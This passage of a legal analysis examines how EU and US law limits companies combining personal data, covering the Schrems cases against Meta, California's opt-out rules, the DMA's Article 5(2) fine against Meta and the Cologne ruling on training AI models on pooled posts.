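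The GDPR allows companies to process special-category data that a person has manifestly made public, and Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court also held that this remark did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, such as records from partner websites and apps, to choose ads for him.

### Data that reveal something indirectly

Some ordinary-looking data also falls under the stricter rules. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required certain people to declare their interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name is processing special-category data, because readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

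Case C-21/23 (2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. The court held that customers' names, delivery addresses and orders were health data, even for medicines sold without a prescription. Customers might have been buying for someone else, but the court found it enough that the medicine was for the customer with a certain degree of probability.

The court did not say what probability is enough. In the heart-rhythm example, buying a cuff alone gave a probability of 5.7 per cent, and all three signals together gave 55 per cent. Whatever the threshold is, joining records can push a customer's probability above it, so a company might need explicit consent to combine records even if it could use some of them separately without it. If the threshold were very low, the law might treat every shopping list as health data, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum worry. A high threshold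 would leave many rough guesses about people's health outside the special rules.

### The Austrian ruling

The Austrian Supreme Court (2025) decided the rest of Schrems's case on 26 November 2025. Meta had argued that personalised advertising was part of its contract with him. The court held that Meta provides this service, including the underlying data aggregation and analysis, to advertisers. Users benefit because they pay nothing, but the court found that advertising is how Meta finances the social network, not what it promises them. Following the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in the German case, the court also rejected legitimate interest as a legal basis for the processing. It ordered Meta to stop processing Schrems's data for personalised advertising.

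Because Meta had no legal ground, the judges did not consider minimisation or purpose limitation. The case therefore ended without any court applying its ruling on time and type to Meta's practices. German judges have been more specific. OLG München's *Löschungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche bei Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten durch Plattformen und Drittanbieter-Tools* (2025), a Munich appeal judgment, treats data processing through third-party tools without adequate consent or a sufficiently defined purpose as a breach of minimisation, and sets 500 euros as appropriate compensation for the loss of control.

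The Austrian court also applied the Court of Justice's rule on mixed data. Meta had stored records of Schrems's visits to the websites of political parties, medical sites and sites for gay men together with his other data. A contract cannot justify processing special-category data, and Schrems had not given explicit consent, so the whole operation was unlawful, including the processing of non-sensitive visits. Meta must obtain his consent before using data about his activity on other sites, except for technical data needed to display a page.

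Schrems lost a broader claim, in which he asked the court to stop Meta from using data from third parties, including other users, "for its own purposes" without his consent. The judges found this too vague to enforce because it did not identify the purposes. That is an obstacle for anyone challenging a combined profile, since only the company knows everything it uses the profile for.

The order protects only Schrems, though courts in other EU countries apply the same regulation. noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025) reports that the case cost more than 200,000 euros over 11 years and resulted in 500 euros in damages.

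### Recommender systems

Social networks also use combined data to choose which posts and videos to show. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, addressed this in September 2026 in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The board accepts that platforms may use personal data to rank content, but it is concerned that inferences and combinations of data may be inaccurate or hard for users to understand.

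It adds that showing someone particular content could count as an automated "decision" under the GDPR if the consequences are serious. The GDPR generally prohibits such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A feed that kept job openings from someone would be more likely to count than one that put hiking videos above cooking videos.

Very large platforms must already offer a version of their recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The board wants platforms to present the options equally and not steer people towards profiling. While a user has the option without profiling turned on, the platform should also stop collecting and processing data to profile them. Otherwise, it could build Ingrid's profile in the background and use it as soon as she switched back.

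The DSA bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with special-category data. The board's guidelines confirm that the ban applies even if the platform has a valid exception under the GDPR, such as consent. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the national authorities that enforce the GDPR wrote them.

### California's common-brand exception

In California, people's right to opt out can depend on whether a company's services have the same brand name. Besides stopping the sale of their data, people can opt out of *sharing*, which the state's privacy act defines as giving data to a third party for *cross-context behavioral advertising*. That is advertising based at least partly on what a person did on services that belong to another company, or have a different brand, from the one the person is deliberately using.

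The definitions, reprinted in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 14. Definitions*, also count a company as a "business" if it controls, or is controlled by, a business and the two share a brand and customers' data. *Control* means holding more than half the voting shares, choosing most of the directors or having a controlling influence over management. A *common brand* is a shared name or trademark from which the average consumer would understand that the companies have the same owner. On the usual reading, data that move between such companies do not reach a third party.

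Suppose Ingrid lives in California and opts out. Halden, a parent company that the act covers, owns the shop outright. The table shows whether her opt-out would stop the watch company from giving the shop her pulse readings for advertising.

| Watch company | Shop | Same brand? | Same control? | Does the opt-out stop the transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Watch, wholly owned | Halden Shop | Yes | Yes | No |
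| Pulsewell, wholly owned | Halden Shop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Halden Watch, 20 per cent owned, brand under licence | Halden Shop | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two rows involve the same owner, the same readings and the same ads. Halden could escape the opt-out by renaming Pulsewell, and perhaps also by merging the two companies and keeping both names, since no separate company would then receive the data. It is less clear whether a small label would be enough, such as the words "from Meta" shown when Instagram opens.

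Californians keep some protections even when businesses share a brand. They can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, including health data, when it uses that information to infer things about them. This right covers the business's own uses as well as transfers. The *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy agency, also restrict how businesses collect and use data. One test is whether consumers would reasonably expect the use, given their relationship with the business and the type of data. Ingrid could argue that nobody expects data from a fitness watch to be used to set an insurance price, even if both products carry the same brand. But she would need a regulator to agree, whereas an opt-out takes effect without any argument.

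Opt-outs became harder to avoid in February 2026, when Disney agreed to pay California $2.75 million to settle allegations that it applied a customer's opt-out only to the streaming service, and often only to the device, where the customer made it. Lowenstein Sandler (2026), a law firm, concludes that a company able to recognise a person across its systems must also apply that person's opt-out across them. Matching records across systems then helps the customer, although the opt-out still does not stop the company from combining its own records.

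### False statements in New Mexico

Many US privacy cases concern what a company told its customers. On 21 October 2026, New Mexico judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz collected data from about 87 million Facebook profiles and a political consultancy used the data to target ads (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026).

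The jury's verdict covered 26 statements Facebook made between 2010 and 2021 about its data practices, misinformation, hate speech and equal enforcement of its rules. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) explains that the count of violations reflected each statement's expected audience, which produced 43,899,720 deceptive or unfair practices, about 21 for each of the state's 2.1 million residents. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219.5 billion. Mathew reduced the amount to about $570 per violation.

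One promise was that Facebook would tell users when apps had misused their data. It told them about two apps out of thousands, according to the judge's order, as summarised in *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). Meta argued that the state had not shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. It also called the fine unconstitutionally large and plans to appeal.

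The penalty was for misleading people about Facebook's practices, so it sets no limit on combining data. If Ingrid's watch company had promised that her pulse readings would never leave its fitness service, a state could sue it under a similar law. If the company had instead written that it "may use information across our services to improve your experience", the statement would probably be true, but she would know little more about the insurance quote. A company can therefore reduce its risk either by changing what it does with data or by writing vaguer policies.

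Such a case is attractive to customers because the state did not have to trace a loss to each person, a requirement that tends to defeat claims over hidden pricing. The appeal may test whether the state can avoid this requirement. Mathew has yet to decide whether to impose measures such as an independent monitor, which could affect Meta's conduct more directly than a fine.

### Rights over an inference

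Ingrid could ask for her data after the insurance quote. Both the GDPR and California's act give her rights over her records, but those rights are weaker for the 81 per cent figure than for the pulse readings it was inferred from.

| Right | Pulse readings | The 81 per cent in the EU | The 81 per cent in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| See it | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it is a trade secret |
| Correct it | Yes, if a reading is wrong | Only if she can show it is inaccurate | Only if she can show it is inaccurate |
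| Delete it | Usually | If the company has no valid ground to keep it | Doubtful |

Access is the strongest of the three. The Austrian court held that personal data include both what the company collected about a person and all information about them that results from processing. Meta had referred Schrems to online tools with 54 links, which showed only the data Meta considered relevant and interesting to users. One list named companies that had sent Meta information about him but didn't show what each had sent. The court ordered Meta to give him all of his data, with their purposes, recipients and sources.

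People can get access to a figure without learning how a company calculated it. Schrems had not asked for the "logic involved" in automated decisions, so the court did not order Meta to disclose it, but Ingrid could ask. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, and the same reasoning might cover a probability that largely determines her premium. In 2025 it added that people are entitled to learn the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data.

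Correction is harder. If the clinic and the cuff were for her father, Ingrid can say so, and the company should revise the estimate. But if her records do resemble those of people with heart conditions, the company can reply that the 81 per cent figure is correct for the group. To help people trace errors, California has since 2026 required a business either to name the source of inaccurate information or to tell the source to correct it, according to the CPPA. This helps when a data broker supplied a wrong address, but less when the business's own model produced the figure.

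The two laws differ most on deletion. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people have a right to see inferences that a business generates internally, even from public information. But the state's right to delete covers only data that the business collected from the consumer, so the company could delete Ingrid's pulse readings at her request and still keep the 81 per cent figure. In the EU she could ask the company to erase both if it had no valid ground to keep them.

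### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt, whose definition of high-risk inferences came up earlier, proposed a new right to close this gap. Before drawing a high-risk inference, a company would have to justify three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

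The person could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. In Ingrid's case, the company would have to show that a heart condition matters to travel cover, which would be easy for an insurer, and test how many customers with an estimate near 81 per cent really have the condition. It would also have to defend using fitness watch data to price insurance, and most of the argument would be about that.

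Part of their complaint was that the Court of Justice had left people with little control over assessments of them. In 2014 the court had held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data. Meta cited that ruling against Schrems, and the Austrian judges rejected the comparison. Later rulings on access and explanation have answered some of the complaint, but they mostly apply after a company has drawn an inference and someone already suspects it.

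One objection to the right is that the GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy, so regulators should enforce those duties before lawmakers add another. This somewhat weakens the third justification but affects the first less, because fairness is a broad standard and companies rarely have to defend their choice of data before they use it. Another objection is that the right could expose business secrets and be expensive to comply with, since a company might make millions of inferences a day. Limiting the right to cover only high-risk inferences would reduce that burden, and the company could justify a model once instead of each inference.

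In 2022, law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman raised a deeper problem with individual rights. Besides the company and the person it judges, machine learning involves a third group, the people whose records trained the model. When the shop learned from 200,000 pharmacy customers which purchases go with a heart drug, Ingrid might have had a right to challenge what it inferred about her. The pharmacy customers, whose data made that inference possible, would have had no inference of their own to challenge. Wachter and Mittelstadt's first justification could address this only if regulators also asked how the company got its training labels.

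### Do the rules favour owners of many services?

Some critics argue that rules against tracking by third parties help companies that own enough services to do without third parties. Economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found evidence for this when they followed more than 27,000 websites as the GDPR took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers for EU visitors by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

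The overall effect faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers. The study also measured which suppliers other companies chose, not the effect of an owner joining its own data. Meta's advertising experiment, in which ads became less effective without purchase data from other companies' sites, is closer to that question. A rule that cut off such data would hurt an advertising company with no shop more than one that runs a shop and can see what people buy.

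How far the objection applies depends on how the law separates first parties from third parties. California separates them by brand, so the first row of the Halden table supports the critics. In the EU, by contrast, the German Facebook case treated records from Meta's other services as third-party data, as Barczentewicz points out in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case*.

Consent rules can still favour a large owner. Suppose half of all people accept any given request to use their data. An owner that asks once for three services gets data from all three for 50 per cent of people. If three separate companies each have to ask, and people answer each request independently, only 12.5 per cent agree to all three. The real gap would be smaller, because someone who accepts one request is more likely to accept the next. An owner that had to ask separately for each service would lose most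 of this advantage, but it could still put all three requests on one screen of its own design.

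## What does the EU's gatekeeper rule forbid?

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, regulates gatekeepers, the very large platform companies that the European Commission designates. Article 5(2) forbids them from combining a person's data across services, or doing three related things, unless the person has had a specific choice and has consented. Under the GDPR, a company can sometimes combine people's data without consent if another legal ground applies, whereas gatekeepers usually need consent. The rule builds on the German order against Facebook, but the Commission can enforce it without defining a market or proving an abuse. The rule has bound the first gatekeepers since March 2024.

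### Which companies and services

The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds for size and reach. It must have had an EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least 75 billion euros in the last financial year. It must also offer the same core platform service in at least three member states, and that service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

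A company can dispute the presumption. Once the Commission has designated it and listed its core platform services, the company has six months to comply. Meta's listed services are currently Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and its advertising service.

Suppose the company that owns Ingrid's three services is a gatekeeper, and that the Commission has listed its messaging app, its shop (where outside merchants also sell) and its advertising service, but not its watch business. The table applies each part of Article 5(2) to something the company might do.

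| Part | What the company may not do without consent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Third-party data | Use data about people on other companies' sites and apps that use its listed services, in order to provide advertising | A health website carries the company's ads. The company records that Ingrid read a page on palpitations and shows her an ad for heart supplements. |
| (b) Combining | Combine data from a listed service with data from its other services or from third parties | The company puts her messages to the clinic, her cuff purchase and her pulse into one profile. |
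| (c) Cross-use | Use data from a listed service in a service it provides separately, or the other way round | The shop sets her insurance price from her pulse readings alone, without adding them to a profile. |
| (d) Signing in | Sign people in to its other services in order to combine data | When Ingrid opens the messaging app, the company also signs her in to the shop. |

The ban on cross-use matters because a company can profit from data without merging any records. It would arguably also apply when each of Ingrid's services computed a score from its own records and shared only the score, since the shop would still be using data about her from the watch. The ban on signing people in covers the easiest form of identity matching, a shared login. The DMA doesn't define "combine", and whether the word covers training an AI model on pooled data is disputed.

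### A specific choice

Consent under Article 5(2) must meet the GDPR's standard, and the user must also have had a "specific choice". The article does not explain this term. Its meaning comes from the law's preamble and from draft guidelines that the European Data Protection Board and European Commission (2025) published for consultation in October 2025. Under these texts, a gatekeeper should offer anyone who refuses consent a less personalised but equivalent version of the service. That version may be worse only as a direct result of the missing data, and the company must warn users of this when it asks for consent.

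If Ingrid refused, the shop could stop recommending cookbooks based on her pulse readings, because it would no longer have the readings, but it could not slow her deliveries or close her wish list.

The draft guidelines also call for a separate opt-in for each purpose, such as personalising content, personalising ads and developing services. Refusing should be as easy as accepting. If a user refuses or withdraws consent, the company may ask again for the same purpose at most once a year.

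The alternatives Meta offers vary in how close they come to "equivalent." People who refuse to combine Messenger with Facebook must open a new Messenger account, where they can transfer their contacts once but cannot see their old conversations. Those who refuse to let Meta use their Facebook data in its games service get only single-player games. Those who refuse this for Facebook Dating cannot use it at all. Meta says it promises Dating users that they will not see their Facebook friends there, and cannot keep that promise without knowing who those friends are. Losing access to Dating is plausibly a direct consequence of refusing, but it leaves the user with no alternative.

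### Why other legal grounds are not enough

Besides consent, Article 5(2) lets a gatekeeper rely on three of the GDPR's grounds: a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, and a task in the public interest. It excludes contract and legitimate interest, the two grounds that a company can most easily claim by its own reasoning. Meta had tried to justify its advertising on both. The exclusion also reflects the DMA's aim of keeping markets open to competitors. Legitimate interest requires weighing the company's interests against one user's privacy, and that test would ignore the advantage over rivals that a gatekeeper gains from millions of combined profiles.

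The exclusion can make it harder to use data to protect people. The GDPR would let the company use the location of Ingrid's watch for the fraud check on her shop account without asking her, but under the DMA it would need her consent or a law that requires such a check. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025), a think tank funded by the law firm Hunton and more than 85 member companies, objects that cybersecurity laws are rarely specific enough to count as a legal obligation. Its members would gain from looser rules, but the objection is reasonable, since a fraud check protects Ingrid and gives the company little advantage over rivals.

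Under the draft guidelines, a gatekeeper does not need consent to use personal data from one service in another if the two are provided together with, or in support of, each other. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this exception covers only data strictly necessary for the connected function, for example when a payment service uses identification details from the platform it supports. A fitness watch probably does not support a shop in the way a payment service does.

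### The fine against Meta

Meta first responded to Article 5(2) in November 2023 by making EU users of Facebook and Instagram choose between agreeing to personalised ads based on combined data and paying a monthly subscription for a version without ads. The European Commission opened a case in March 2024 and, on 23 April 2025, fined Meta 200 million euros (*Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the fine covers March to November 2024, when users had only these two options.

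Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth* describes the two breaches the Commission found. Meta had not offered a version that used less personal data but was otherwise equivalent to the one with personalised ads, and users could not freely consent to Meta combining their data.

The law allows the alternative to be of lower quality if that is a direct result of having less data. The law scholar Barczentewicz explains in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* that the Commission treated Meta's fee as a condition of access, which this exception does not cover. On this view, if the personalised version is free, the less personalised one must be free too. Meta could have argued that the fee was a drawback similar to lower quality. At Meta's current prices, someone who uses Facebook and Instagram on a phone pays 12.99 euros a month to avoid ads on both, or about 156 euros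 a year.

Meta has appealed. In *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, Lamb, its vice president for legal matters, relies on the 2023 judgment in the German case, which allowed for "an appropriate fee". He adds that other companies in Europe may still offer the choice that the Commission denies Meta.

The judgment interpreted the GDPR, however, and the Commission regards the specific choice as a separate requirement of the DMA. A fee could therefore be compatible with free consent and still breach Article 5(2). Meta's stronger objection is that the article itself mentions neither a free version nor a less personalised one. The appeal appears to be pending, and the court will have to decide how much the preamble can add to the article's requirements.

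The fine was small for a company of Meta's size. It was about 1.3 per cent of the maximum, which Barczentewicz puts at 15.2 billion euros, or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The larger threat was further fines for each period in which Meta failed to comply.

### Less personalised ads

In November 2024, before the decision, Meta added a free option with less personalised ads, some of which interrupt browsing. These ads still depend on a person's age, gender, location and device, the content they are viewing, and how they respond to ads. Lamb writes that this option uses almost 90 per cent less data than personalised ads.

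He does not explain what Meta counted. The percentage could refer to records, types of data or bytes, and none of these measures how much a company can infer. GraphProfiler needed only a small share of a Reddit user's posts for most of its inferences, so a tenth of the data can be enough if it includes the revealing parts.

Meta's figures suggest that less personalised ads are much less effective. Lamb reports 70 per cent fewer conversions, such as purchases, on Meta's own services and 61 per cent fewer elsewhere. If advertisers spent the same amount, a 61 per cent fall would make each conversion cost about 2.6 times as much. In Meta's earlier experiment with off-site data, the cost rose by only 31 per cent. Lamb calls the new figures early feedback and doesn't say how Meta compared the two groups. People who choose less personalised ads may seldom respond to ads anyway.

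He also reports that users closed nearly nine times as many ads for reasons such as being irrelevant or repetitive, an increase of almost 800 per cent. This is hard to interpret without the starting figure, because it could mean a rise from one ad in 10,000 to nine, or from one in 100 to nine.

The Commission wrote to Meta in July 2025 that the new option needed more work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025). In its December notice, *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), the Commission acknowledged Meta's promise of new screens and described this as the first effective choice of its kind on Meta's networks. Meta began showing the screens in January 2026 and planned to make them impossible to dismiss from March. Users first choose between paying and seeing ads. Those who accept ads must then choose between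 personalised and less personalised ones.

### Criticism of the new screens

BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, examined the new screens in March 2026. In *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), it credits Meta with removing a page that had told people they were "all set" before they reached the choice between the two kinds of ads. BEUC infers from the page's design, not from data about users, that a vast majority had stopped there and never seen the choice. The page could have had a large effect. If 60 of 100 people who accepted ads stopped at "all set", and 30 per cent of the rest picked less personalised ads, only 12 of the 100 would have ended up with them, compared with 30 if everyone had seen the choice.

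BEUC's remaining objections are about how Meta presents the options. The option for less personalised ads still appears only on a later screen, and the wording favours personalised ads. The new screens probably also start from each person's previous setting. If most people had never reached the choice, that setting would be personalised ads, and anyone who wanted something else would have to change it.

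BEUC also argues that the ad breaks make the service worse and are not a direct result of the missing data. Barczentewicz thinks the Commission might accept them as a permitted loss of quality. BEUC's reading seems closer to the draft guidelines, because Meta could show ads chosen from less data without interrupting users. The breaks may replace some of the lost income, but the Commission held in its decision against Meta that the DMA does not guarantee gatekeepers their earlier profits.

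Three campaign groups, Check My Ads, noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, go further in their *Joint open letter to enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026). They ask for all three options to appear on the first screen. They also argue that less personalised ads themselves require consent, because Meta still uses what people view and which ads they respond to. If that is right, a person who refuses everything still has no free version. Barczentewicz asks whether Meta combines these data across services. He suggests that Meta could avoid the problem by running separate ad systems for Facebook and Instagram, though small advertisers would then have to split their budgets and manage two campaigns.

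BEUC and the letter's signatories want the Commission to impose periodic fines. The Commission does not appear to have taken any further formal step on Meta's ads since then. In December 2025 it said it would collect evidence on how many people take up the new options, but neither it nor Meta appears to have published any figures. The main question about Article 5(2), whether it reduces a gatekeeper's data advantage in practice, therefore remains unanswered. Zolna argues in *The Law and Economics of Art. 5(2) DMA* that the rule can do so in theory but that its effect depends on what users choose.

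### The case against the rule

Lamb writes for Meta, which paid the fine and earns almost all of its income from advertising. His main economic argument is that personalised ads help small businesses find customers. Barczentewicz, who writes for the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), makes the same point and criticises the Commission for treating harm to advertisers as irrelevant. In his reading, the Commission recognises only one limit, its power in exceptional circumstances to suspend an obligation that would endanger the economic viability of a gatekeeper's EU business. Zolna, at the University of Marburg, also finds too little economic argument in the decision, though he sees weaknesses in Meta's newer model as well. A full account of the rule's economic effects would also have to include the competitors it is supposed to help, which cannot build comparable profiles.

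ICLE, which describes itself as a nonpartisan research centre and judges regulation mainly by its economic effects, warns that the draft guidelines would lead to many more consent requests. It notes that the Commission had just proposed rules to reduce cookie banners. CIPL calculates that three two-option choices under the GDPR give a user eight possible combinations, and that five more such choices under the DMA would raise this to 256.

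The calculation is correct, but the burden is smaller than it suggests, because a user would answer eight questions, not choose from 256 settings. The draft guidelines also tell companies to merge requests that have the same purpose. Still, eight questions are enough to make people impatient. Ignoring a request does not count as consent, which protects people who are tired of being asked. But when a screen blocks Instagram until the person taps something, many will tap whatever removes it fastest, so the design of the buttons may matter more than the explanation above them.

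### What the rule does not cover

Article 5(2) restricts combinations of personal data that involve at least one listed service. An owner of eight services, two of them listed, could pair them in 28 ways. In 15 pairs neither service is listed, so the GDPR would restrict the combination but the DMA would not. Ingrid's company could therefore buy a pharmacy chain and an insurer and pass prescriptions from one to the other, and Article 5(2) would not apply. A company that owned only pharmacies and insurers could not be a gatekeeper, whatever its size, because neither is a core platform service.

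Services can also be removed from the list. The Commission removed Facebook Marketplace from Meta's list in April 2025, and in June 2026 the EU's General Court annulled the original listing, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026). This may have little effect on combining data, because Facebook itself remains on the list. Meta would still need consent to combine Facebook data with Marketplace data if the two count as separate services.

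The rule also doesn't cover data from a single service. The European Data Protection Board and European Commission give the example of data that a service gets directly from a person's use of it, without using data from anywhere else. The rule therefore allows Facebook to keep profiling people based on what they do on Facebook.

Refusing consent also does not protect a person from what the company learns from other people's data. If enough customers of the pharmacy and the shop let the company combine their records, it can apply the pattern it finds to Ingrid's shop purchases, even if she has refused every request under Article 5(2).

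### The duty to share search data

Article 5(2) keeps a gatekeeper's data apart, but Article 6(11) makes Google give some of its data to competitors. Rival search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web, can ask for records of what people searched for and clicked on, which Google must first anonymise. The Commission specified how in July 2026. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, D'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to break that protection. They built profiles of 98,501 real people from public sources, such as conference programmes, and looked for their searches in a sample supplied by Google's parent company, Alphabet. They identified about 93 people, or 0.094 per cent, and each identification took an average of three hours' work and cost an average of 105 euros. They judged the risk insignificant because it was below 0.47 per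 cent, a threshold they had derived from existing standards. Google staff checked the matches, and the result may not hold for people who leave different public traces. The Commission's measures protect only the people who search, not the people they search for. If Ingrid's sister typed Ingrid's full name and "irregular heartbeat", and the software that filters out names missed it, Google would pass the query to its rivals.

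## Can these rules reach AI models trained on pooled data?

Article 5(2) of the DMA prohibits a gatekeeper from combining personal data across its services without consent, but the DMA does not define "combine". In May 2025 a German court ruled that the word does not cover putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set without matching them by person. Meta began training four days later.

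### The Cologne case

Meta had announced the training on 14 April 2025. It planned to use what adults in the EU had posted publicly on the two networks, including comments, reviews, photos, videos and audio with their metadata. On 12 May the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The judges heard the case on 22 May and refused the order the next day (case 15 UKl 2/25).

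A ruling of this kind is provisional. The judges reviewed the law only summarily, and each side had to show only that its version of the facts was probably right. The judges had no time to ask the Commission for its opinion or the EU's Court of Justice for an interpretation, and they left a possible referral to a full trial. The association's application also did not cover people's conversations with Meta's AI assistant, although Meta planned to train on those too. In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) notes that Meta's objection form allows training even on private messages if someone in the chat shares them with the assistant.

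While the training was under way, a Dutch foundation made another attempt to stop it in a different German court. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed its application because the foundation had known of Meta's plan since April and waited too long to claim urgency. The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful.

### Why the judges saw no combination

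The Cologne judges accepted that pooling lets a gatekeeper benefit from owning several services, which is the advantage Article 5(2) aims to limit. Some German legal scholars conclude that pooling data for AI training therefore counts as combining. The judges replied that the article bans a list of particular acts, not every use of that advantage. In their reading, a company combines data only if it deliberately links one service's data about a person with another service's data about the same person.

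The judges relied partly on the history of Article 5(2), which grew out of the German Facebook case about attaching data to people's accounts. The article also lets a user consent to the combination, which they thought made sense only if the data were about that one user. They added that lawmakers did not seem to have had AI training in mind, but conceded that the English word "combining" could also describe putting two sets of data together.

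The history supports those who say the rules do not cover AI training, but their argument about consent is weaker than it looks. Meta gave every user a form for refusing the training, and a company that can record refusals could record consent in the same way. On the history, Pesch replies that lawmakers wanted to stop gatekeepers from amassing data that rivals could not match, and that this aim does not depend on the technology.

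The association also relied only on the ban on combining, so the judges did not rule on the ban on cross-use, which applies even if nobody links two records. If Meta's assistant counts as a separate service, training it on Facebook posts without consent might breach that ban even on the Cologne court's reading. Meta could reply that the assistant is part of Facebook because it is built into the app, but Meta would have to make the same argument for Instagram and WhatsApp.

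### Would removing names keep the posts apart?

The judges gave weight to Meta's steps to de-identify the posts. These included removing details such as phone and credit card numbers and breaking the text into tokens, according to *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a commentary by Freshfields, a law firm that welcomed the ruling. Both sides agreed that the result was not fully anonymous. Breaking the text into tokens adds little protection, because the tokens stay in order and still spell out the original sentence.

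Suppose the company also removes every name, and that Ingrid writes publicly on Facebook that she drives a bus, lives in Kassel and keeps greyhounds. On Instagram she mentions the same three things and her irregular heartbeat. If 1 person in 500 drives a bus, 1 in 400 lives in Kassel and 1 in 1,000 keeps greyhounds, and the three are independent, 1 person in 200 million would match all three by chance. Among 20 million other people who post publicly, an average of 0.1 would match. Anyone comparing the two accounts could be about 91 per cent confident that the same person wrote both, without seeing a name.

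That shows what someone could do with the training set, which differs from what the model does with it. Training processes passages in a mixed order and adjusts the model slightly after each batch. Ingrid's two posts would probably never appear together, and two posts among billions might leave no usable trace. The Cologne judges relied on a similar view, that information appearing only once in training tends to get lost among the rest.

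Models can still connect facts from separate documents if something links the documents. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training language models on the distances between known cities and one city identified only by a code. Some of the models could then identify the city as Paris, although no document had named it. The code appeared in every document, though, and a fondness for greyhounds is a much weaker link. The risk is higher for someone with thousands of public comments that repeat the same unusual details, and for people in photos, since deleting a name from a caption leaves the face in the picture.

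Removing names therefore makes links less likely but does not rule them out. The judges could reasonably say that Meta was not trying to link anyone's posts, but the model may still have learned some links.

Some harms don't require linking a person's data across businesses. A language model could learn from strangers' posts how people with heart trouble write, and an insurer could then use it to check Ingrid's emails for the same patterns.

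### Legitimate interest and sensitive posts

Under the GDPR, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional habits. They found that training on anonymous data, artificial data or AI conversations alone would not work as well as training on the posts. When they weighed Meta's interest against people's rights, they counted it in Meta's favor that anyone could already read the posts or find them through a search engine.

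The judges were less sure that people could have expected this use. Meta first told users about it in June 2024, so they held that people could expect it only for posts made from 26 June 2024 onwards. For older posts, going back to the day someone opened their account, the decisive safeguard was that people had about six weeks to object or make their posts private.

That safeguard does not cover what other people post. If Ingrid's sister wrote publicly about Ingrid's heartbeat, only the sister could keep that post out of the training set. Nobody could object to posts by schools, clubs and companies. The judges acknowledged both gaps but thought the remaining intrusion was minor.

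Special-category data were a harder problem. The judges were certain that the training set would contain some, and under the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling that was enough to bring the whole set under the prohibition on processing such data. An exception covers what people post about their own health on a public account, because they have made it public themselves, but no exception covered what users had posted about others.

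The judges avoided this by applying the reasoning of a 2019 ruling on search engines, under which the prohibition applies to a search engine only after the person concerned asks it to remove a result. They held that AI training should work the same way as long as the company is not targeting sensitive facts. Otherwise, they reasoned, nobody could train a generative model on large amounts of data in the EU. The EU's AI Act states that such models need vast amounts of data, and the judges saw no sign in it that lawmakers intended to prevent such training.

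The comparison is imperfect, because a search engine can drop a link immediately, but a company cannot easily remove one post from a trained model. The judges conceded this. Meta told them that it would leave such data out of later training rounds, so that the information would fade. Pesch objects more fundamentally that the GDPR does not allow legitimate interest as a ground for processing special-category data.

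### What the Commission's decision settles

In Cologne, Meta also relied on the Commission's decision of 23 April 2025, C(2025) 2091, which had fined it for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised ads. The decision was still unpublished, and Meta gave the court only an excerpt of less than two pages. Pesch describes the hearing from the accounts of two people who were there. After reading the excerpt, the judges reportedly said that the training would clearly breach the DMA. They had suggested that Meta wait two or three months or start with posts from one network, but Meta had refused, calling the second option impossible. Judges are free to change their minds after a hearing, and the next day they ruled that the training would not breach the DMA. One of the two sources was involved on the association's side, but Pesch found their accounts consistent.

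Commentators disagree about what the decision means for AI training. Freshfields reads it as distinguishing joining data user by user from using de-identified data for broader purposes such as AI. Torraco and Brogi (2025), in *The Illusion of Choice*, cite it for the opposite view, that Article 5(2)(b) applies whatever the purpose of the processing. Pesch thinks the decision does not address the scope of the ban.

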